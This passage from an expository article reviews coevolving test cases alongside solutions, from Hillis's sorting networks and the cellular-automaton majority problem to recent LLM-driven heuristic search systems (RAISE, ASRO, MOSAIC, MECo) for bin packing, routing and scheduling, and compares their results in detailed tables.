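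Expert sets avoid this problem but are often small. With 20 opponents, as in the prisoner's dilemma, each accounts for five percentage points of the final score. Adding experts helps only if they play differently. Ten versions of the same program may share a weakness, and a strategy that exploits it would appear to beat ten experts.

An attacker's result is informative mainly when the attacker wins. If an attacker holds a strategy to a score of 10%, the worst-case score can't be higher than 10%. If the attacker fails, a better one might still succeed. In a game as small as the two-choice prisoner's dilemma, researchers can find the worst-case score by playing the strategy against all 32 opponents.

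The right test depends on who the strategy will face. A tournament player needs to do well against skilled opponents, and a few losses to weak ones may matter less. A program that anyone can study and attack needs to be tested against opponents trained to beat it, even if its average result is excellent.

The amount of computation needed also affects the choice. Jaśkowski and colleagues played a billion games to rate their 500,000 random Othello players, but other researchers can reuse that set to test any new player. An attacker learns the weaknesses of one program, so researchers have to train a new attacker for each program they test.

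## Evolving the test cases along with the solutions

A search can look for difficult cases while it runs, instead of leaving an attacker to find them afterwards. It keeps one population of solutions and another of test cases. Solutions score highly for passing tests, and tests score highly for making solutions fail, so tests that expose faults leave more offspring and tests that every solution passes die out. A small, changing set of tests may be as effective as a much larger fixed set.

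Evolving the tests can help with the program that looks for the largest number in a list but starts with 0 as its best so far. Among 100 random lists of five numbers, only about three will be all negative and expose the fault. If the tests evolve, only those lists earn credit, and their copies soon fill the test set. The program's score then drops sharply, and a correct program can replace it.

### How evolved tests go wrong

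The same example shows how a test set can become too narrow. Once every test is an all-negative list, a program that returns the number closest to zero gets them all right, but on a list of positive numbers it returns the smallest instead of the largest.

Tests can also become impossible to pass. If the task is to return the largest number in a list and the rules allow an empty list, every program fails on the empty list, so it scores highly as a test. If empty lists fill the test population, all programs score zero and selection has no basis for preferring one over another. Counterexamples from a solver avoid this problem when the solver also supplies a correct output.

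Even a difficult test that some program can pass may look nothing like the cases a user has. A company that packs only small parcels doesn't need a rule that works for huge ones, and is worse off if handling huge parcels makes the rule waste space on small ones. Most designs therefore keep some ordinary cases in the set, limit how far the tests can drift, or reward tests for being moderately difficult.

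### Hillis's sorting networks

In *Co-evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure*, Hillis (1990) evolved 16-channel sorting networks, aiming for as few comparators as possible. The complete test set of 65,519 binary inputs was far too large to run on every network in every generation.

Hillis first scored the networks on samples of inputs. He then added a second population, whose members were sets of 10 to 20 test inputs. He placed both populations on a grid and tested each network on the inputs at its position. He scored each network on the inputs it sorted, and each test set on the inputs the network failed to sort.

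| 16-channel network | Comparators |
|---|---|
| Bose and Nelson's design, 1962 | 65 |
| Hillis's best without coevolved tests | 65 |
| Hillis's best with coevolved tests | 61 |
| Green's design, 1969, the best known | 60 |

Hillis gave two reasons for the improvement. Without coevolved tests, the population tended to settle on good but imperfect networks, whereas the evolving tests kept exposing the networks' weaknesses. Scoring also took less computing time, because the computer didn't spend it on inputs that nearly every network could already sort.

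The experiment is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. The table compares only the best networks Hillis found, so it doesn't show how often coevolution helped. He also gave the first generation the 32 comparators that the best known designs start with. His encoding allowed between 60 and 120 comparators, so the search could equal Green's record but not beat it. In 1995, Hugues Juillé found 16-channel networks with 60 comparators using an evolutionary method without coevolved tests, so coevolved tests were not necessary for a result this good.

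### The majority problem

Juillé later worked on the majority problem for cellular automata, where the difficulty of the tests matters more. A cellular automaton is a row of cells, each on or off, that all update at once by the same local rule. In the usual version of the problem, 149 cells form a ring, and each cell's next state depends only on its own state and those of the three neighbours on either side. If most cells start on, all of them must end up on, and otherwise all must end up off.

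A rule specifies the next state for each of the 128 patterns that seven cells can form, so there are 2¹²⁸ rules. Land and Belew proved in 1995 that no rule of this kind can solve the problem for every starting pattern and ring size. Researchers therefore search for the most accurate rule, and some tests will always be too hard.

If starting patterns earn points only for defeating rules, they soon evolve towards a near tie, such as 75 cells on and 74 off. Jan Paredis reported in 1997 that this kind of coevolution failed to produce good rules. The patterns stayed close to a tie but shifted back and forth between a majority of on cells and a majority of off cells, and the rules adapted to each shift.

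Juillé and Pollack (1998), in *Coevolving the "Ideal" Trainer*, changed the score to discourage such tests. Each member of their test population is a density (the share of cells that are on), and the computer draws a new random pattern with that density in every generation. This stops rules from memorising particular patterns. When a pattern defeats a rule, it earns credit according to:

ln 2 + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

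Here p is the rule's accuracy on patterns of that density. The credit is zero when p is one half, the accuracy of a random guess. The table shows the effect for a single rule.

| Rule's accuracy at this density | Credit for each failure | Average credit per pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.020 | 0.008 |
| 80% | 0.193 | 0.039 |
| 90% | 0.368 | 0.037 |
| 99% | 0.637 | 0.006 |

The score is highest for densities that the rule usually, but not always, gets right. As the rules improve, the highest-scoring densities move closer to one half, so the tests gradually get harder. The full score also gives extra weight to defeating rules that few other patterns defeat, much like competitive fitness sharing.

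The next table compares the best resulting rule with one Gács, Kurdyumov and Levin designed by hand in 1978 and one Andre, Bennett and Koza evolved with GP in 1996. Each cell in the test patterns was equally likely to be on or off.

| Rule | 149 cells | 599 cells | 999 cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designed by hand | 81.5% | 77.3% | 75.9% |
| Evolved with GP | 82.4% | 76.4% | 73.0% |
| Evolved with coevolved tests | 86.3% | 82.2% | 80.4% |

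All three rules do worse on larger rings, partly because the task gets harder. The share of cells that are on is typically about 4 percentage points away from half in a ring of 149 cells, but only 1.6 points away in a ring of 999. Between the smallest and largest rings, the hand-designed rule lost 5.6 percentage points and the coevolved rule lost 5.9. The GP rule lost 9.4 and fell behind the hand-designed one, which suggests that it depended more on the ring size used in its search.

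The coevolved rule therefore kept its advantage on larger rings, but it no longer holds the record. In 2008, Wolz and de Oliveira reported a rule, found with a different evolutionary search, that was about 89% accurate on 149 cells.

### Hard cases close to the training set

Recent work applies these ideas to LLM-driven evolution, largely because evolved bin-packing rules often fail to transfer. *RAISE* (Liu, Figalli and colleagues, 2026) adds an adversary to the kind of search used by Evolution of Heuristics (EoH). A language model writes the heuristics, and an evolutionary search without a language model looks for instances on which they perform poorly.

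For bin packing, the search starts with five instances whose item sizes follow a Weibull distribution. Every five generations, it takes the best heuristic so far and looks for the item sizes on which that heuristic does worst. Each candidate distribution is a mix of nine basic shapes, such as mostly small items or two separate clusters, and 18 numbers describe the mix. If a candidate lies more than a set distance from the nearest training instance, the search pulls it back to that distance. It then adds the instance on which the heuristic did worst to the training set and scores every heuristic again.

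Liu and colleagues found that selecting for the worst-case score can be unstable, because one odd instance can determine that score, so their system selects for the average score over the growing set of instances.

They tested the final heuristic on 60 datasets covering five other distributions, three numbers of items and four bin capacities. The table gives the average excess over the lower bound.

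| Heuristic | 1,000 items | 5,000 items | 10,000 items | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EoH, trained on the five instances | 7.92% | 4.66% | 3.78% | 5.45% |
| EoH-S, trained on 128 varied instances | 3.09% | 1.82% | 1.47% | 2.13% |
| Best Fit | 2.65% | 1.96% | 1.69% | 2.10% |
| RAISE | 2.70% | 1.72% | 1.43% | 1.95% |

RAISE removed most of the performance loss that ordinary training caused on unfamiliar distributions. It beat Best Fit by only 0.15 percentage points, and Best Fit was slightly better with 1,000 items. The winning rule relies mainly on proportions, such as the share of a bin's free space that would remain, whereas c12 used fixed numbers of units. Using proportions probably helps the rule transfer between bin capacities.

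Liu and colleagues tried four distance limits. On the datasets with 5,000 items and a capacity of 200, the excess ranged from 1.67% to 2.86% depending on the limit, compared with 1.95% for Best Fit. The table uses the limit that gave 1.67%. Those datasets are part of the test set, so the reported average may be somewhat too favourable.

The paper also claims that existing methods degrade by up to 19 times when the distribution changes. That figure comes from comparing EoH's excess of 5.30% on exponentially distributed items with 0.27% for one version of RAISE, so it doesn't measure how much any method's own results worsen after a change.

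Results on two other tasks were closer. In job scheduling, RAISE's schedules were 1.2% shorter than EoH's with 20 machines and 0.1% shorter with 10. In vehicle routing, RAISE did slightly better than EoH with fleets of 5 and 10 vehicles and slightly worse with 15.

### A game between solvers and generators

RAISE attacks only the current best heuristic. ASRO, the system in *Game-Theoretic Co-Evolution for LLM-Based Heuristic Discovery* (Ke, Li and colleagues, 2026), also keeps earlier opponents, as a hall of fame does, but calculates a weight for each one. A language model writes both the solvers and the programs that generate instances for them.

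Suppose there are two solvers and two generators, and the table gives each solver's average distance from a good reference solution.

| | Generator A | Generator B |
|---|---|---|
| Solver 1 | 2% | 10% |
| Solver 2 | 6% | 4% |

If the generator must be chosen without knowing which of these solvers will play, the best mixture is A 60% of the time and B 40%, which gives either solver an average gap of 5.2%. The language model then tries to write a new solver that does well against that mixture. A solver that beat B but failed on A would score badly, even if B were the newest generator. The system also writes a new generator to defeat the best mixture of solvers, adds both programs to the table and solves the game again. The experiments ran for eight rounds.

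At least 30% to 40% of the training instances come from a fixed, ordinary generator to keep the cases from drifting too far. Ke and colleagues found that much lower shares could lead solvers to overfit the evolved generators, while much higher shares left little room for coevolution.

They mainly compare their method with EoH, which used the same language model and way of searching for programs but trained only on the ordinary generator. The table shows the results for bin packing, again as the percentage of extra bins.

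| Test instances | EoH | ASRO |
|---|---|---|
| Weibull sizes, as in ordinary training | 1.56% | 1.20% |
| Falkenauer U (uniform sizes) | 5.00% | 4.53% |
| Falkenauer T (three items fill each bin exactly) | 12.11% | 7.11% |
| Hard28, random order | 8.40% | 8.06% |
| Hard28, smallest items first | 40.02% | 12.45% |

ASRO did better on every set, including the distribution EoH had trained on, so its robustness did not worsen its results there. The biggest gain was on items that arrived in order of size, where Best Fit and First Fit also needed 40.02% more bins. One of ASRO's published generators sorts its items and then shuffles them in blocks. The gain may therefore come from training on partly sorted sequences, and adding a few such sequences to EoH's training set might have had a similar effect.

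Ke and colleagues used seven families of published instances for vehicle routing, and ASRO had the smaller gap on all of them. On the largest and most varied family, the gap fell from 25.7% to 13.7%. ASRO's solvers build routes one customer at a time, so they are still far behind the specialised routing program that supplied the reference solutions.

### Specialists for different kinds of case

A search can also respond to difficult cases by keeping several heuristics. *MOSAIC* (Gungordu, Xiong and Fekri, 2026) divides the possible instances into a grid by measurable features. For the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities, these features include the distribution of distances between cities. Each cell holds up to three instances, the heuristic that does best on them, and written notes about what works there.

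The system repeatedly picks two heuristics from distant parts of the grid. A language model writes a program that generates and alters instances. An evolutionary loop uses this program to find instances where the first heuristic beats the second by as much as possible, then instances where the second beats the first by as much as possible. A decision tree identifies which features predict the winner, and the new instances go into the matching cells. The language model then uses the notes to combine the two heuristics or adapt one to a neglected region. A new heuristic replaces an old one only in cells where it does better.

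At the end, the system picks a few heuristics that complement one another on a validation set. The training instances had 50 cities. In the main tests, every method submitted its three best heuristics, and only the shortest of their three routes counted for each instance. The table shows how much longer these routes were than the optimal ones, averaged over nine runs, when GPT-5-nano wrote the heuristics.

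| Method | 50 cities | 100 cities | 200 cities |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReEvo | 13.2% | 16.8% | 19.9% |
| EoH-S | 6.4% | 11.3% | 16.0% |
| PathWise | 6.6% | 10.0% | 15.2% |
| MOSAIC | 6.0% | 9.1% | 12.2% |

MOSAIC's lead over the best alternative grew from 6% at the training size to 20% with 200 cities, which is evidence of transfer to larger problems. The test sets also included cities arranged in grids and rings.

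MOSAIC also did well on the knapsack problem, which involves choosing the most valuable items within a weight limit. But with 500 items, a simple hand-written greedy rule came within 0.135% of the optimum on its own, while the best of MOSAIC's three heuristics came within 0.177%. When GPT-4o-mini wrote the heuristics, MOSAIC came within 0.133%, about level with the greedy rule.

MOSAIC's generator can also produce extremely hard instances. On its 50-city instances, five traditional heuristics built routes that were on average 182% longer than the optimum, whereas a greedy rule's routes were 22% longer than the optimum on the ordinary test set. Such instances are useful for telling heuristics apart, but results on them are a poor guide to how a heuristic would do on a typical set of cities.

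### More problems without an adversary

Training cases can be varied without an opponent. In *Multi-Task Evolution for Zero-Shot Cross-Problem Generalization Using LLMs*, Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2026) train heuristics on several versions of a problem and test them on combinations not used in the search. They tried their system, MECo, on vehicle routing and factory scheduling.

In vehicle routing, each of the four training problems adds one constraint to the basic task, such as delivery times or a limit on route length, and has ten training instances with 50 customers. The search first evolves a separate population for each problem, then combines pairs of populations. Heuristics for problems with both delivery times and a route limit descend from the two matching populations, and their score is the average of their results on the two original problems. The search has no instances with both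 constraints.

The system gives priority to pairs of populations whose heuristics already work fairly well on each other's problems. If the first population's average cost on the second problem is 10% higher than the second population's, and the second population's average cost on the first problem is 4% higher than the first population's, the gap between them is the average, 7%. The system combines pairs with smaller gaps first, as long as the combination is new.

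Xie and colleagues tested the heuristics on 12 unseen versions of each problem, with 1,000 instances of each version and twice as many customers or operations as in training. Every method could generate 2,000 heuristics from the same four training problems and submit four. A method's score on each version was the lowest average cost among its four submitted heuristics.

| Method | Routing distance, unseen versions | Schedule length, unseen versions |
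|---|---|---|
| EoH | 23.49 | 1,540.1 |
| HSEvo | 22.58 | 1,516.0 |
| MoH | 22.55 | 1,487.3 |
| MECo | 22.11 | 1,474.4 |

MECo's average was 2.0% better than the strongest alternative in routing and 0.9% better in scheduling. The routing lead is uncertain because there were only three runs, and the standard deviations for MECo (0.43) and MoH (0.57) were larger than or about equal to the difference between the two methods. A follow-up on scheduling with ten runs per method provides firmer evidence, since adding MECo's way of combining problems to EoH and ReEvo significantly improved both.

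The evidence for choosing compatible pairs is weaker. When Xie and colleagues picked pairs at random, the routing distance rose from 22.11 to 22.41 and the schedule length from 1,474.4 to 1,475.3. Both changes are small compared with the variation between runs of one version or the other.

### Harder cases, more variety or more computation

A coevolving search usually uses harder and more varied cases than an ordinary one, and it also runs more programs on more cases. If coevolution beats a fixed training set, that result alone doesn't show which of these differences matters.

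The best evidence comes from ASRO's experiments on the travelling salesman problem. Ke and colleagues gave EoH a fixed mixture of city layouts, including clusters, grids and rings, to test the effect of variety without an adversary. They also tried coevolution in which each side faced only the latest opponent, to test whether keeping old opponents helps. The table shows how much longer the routes were, on average, than the shortest known ones, by number of cities.

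| Training | Up to 200 | 201 to 500 | 501 to 1,000 | Over 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EoH, one layout | 0.77% | 1.99% | 3.40% | 4.20% |
| EoH, mixture of layouts | 0.44% | 1.17% | 2.03% | 3.66% |
| Latest opponent only | 0.30% | 1.06% | 2.22% | 3.50% |
| Full ASRO | 0.23% | 0.67% | 1.73% | 2.82% |
| ASRO, limited to 2,200 seconds | 0.32% | 0.94% | 2.42% | 3.99% |

Varied layouts alone achieved 39% to 82% of ASRO's improvement, depending on problem size. Facing only the latest opponent did better than the mixture in three of the four groups. Keeping earlier opponents improved results further in all four, as one would expect if it reduces cycling.

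With the time limit, ASRO still beat EoH in every group but kept only about 15% of its advantage on the largest problems. EoH's results hardly depend on the limit because it soon stops improving on its fixed training set. A longer run therefore helps mainly if the search has new cases to learn from. The table doesn't include EoH with mixed layouts under the same time limit, which would be the fairest comparison for the last row.

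In RAISE, removing the adversary raised the average excess from 1.95% to 3.60%. But the full version also ran heuristics on instances about 17,880 times, compared with 5,000 for EoH, mainly because it scored each heuristic on about 15 instances instead of five. Ten varied instances might have prepared EoH for other distributions, though more Weibull instances probably would not have. The EoH-S result is consistent with this. Training on 128 varied instances reduced the excess to 2.13% without an adversary, although it took far more computation.

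How the adversary searches can matter more than having one. When Liu and colleagues replaced the nine basic shapes with unstructured random changes, the excess was 3.98%, worse than with no adversary. The value of the distance limit is unclear. One version without it had an excess of 2.01%, almost the same as the full system, while another had 5.96%. The paper's descriptions of the two versions overlap, so it is hard to tell what caused the difference.

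In MOSAIC, evolving the instances made a fairly small contribution. The average gap across several tests was 9.57% for the full system, 10.24% with a fixed set of instances, and 13.12% without the grid. Removing the grid also removed the specialists, the local comparisons and the stored notes, so the last figure doesn't isolate the effect of any one of them. Still, the comparison suggests that how the search used its cases mattered more than whether an adversary supplied them.

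These results agree with the earlier experiments by Helmuth and colleagues, where random examples that changed frequently did at least as well as counterexamples. Random examples are easy to generate, so any adversarial method needs to outperform them. An adversary should help most when the damaging cases are too rare for random sampling to find.

### One general heuristic or several specialists

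RAISE produces a single heuristic for all cases, while MOSAIC and MECo produce several. A single heuristic is easier to check and maintain, and nobody has to decide when to use it. One simple rule can also perform well, as Best Fit did when it came first overall in the benchmark of 12 packing datasets.

A specialist can do better on its own kind of case because it doesn't have to work well on others. Gungordu and colleagues support this with the no-free-lunch theorem, but the theorem doesn't rule out a heuristic that does best on every kind of instance found in practice. The experimental evidence is more persuasive. For example, the packing rule FSW clearly beat Best Fit on data similar to what it was evolved on.

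The benefit of specialists depends on how often the user chooses the right one. Suppose two kinds of case are equally common. A general heuristic wastes 4% on both, and each specialist wastes 2% on its own kind and 10% on the other. If the user chooses the right specialist with probability a, the average waste is 2a + 10(1 − a) percent, so the specialists are better only if a is above 75%.

The requirement can be much stricter in practice. FSW's excess was about 3.5 percentage points lower than Best Fit's on the kind of data it was evolved on, but averaged about 107 points higher across the 12 packing datasets. With losses that large, using FSW on the wrong kind of data just over 3% of the time would cancel its advantage.

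For some problems, the user doesn't have to choose a heuristic in advance. The length of a route is easy to measure, so a computer can run three heuristics and keep the shortest result, which takes three times the computation. MOSAIC is scored as if the user does this. The scores are realistic for route planning, but they don't test whether the grid could be used to pick the right specialist from an instance's features.

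Online packing doesn't allow this, because each item has to go into a bin before the next one arrives. MECo's scores raise a similar question, since they use the best of four heuristics for each new version of a problem. With 1,000 test instances, luck in that choice should have little effect on the score, but a user would need some instances of the new problem to find out which heuristic to use.

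Recent records can supply those instances. A warehouse could replay last week's items through each rule and use the rule that would have needed the fewest bins. This works if next week's items are similar. If they may change suddenly, a general rule is safer, or the warehouse can keep replaying new records and switch when another rule does better.
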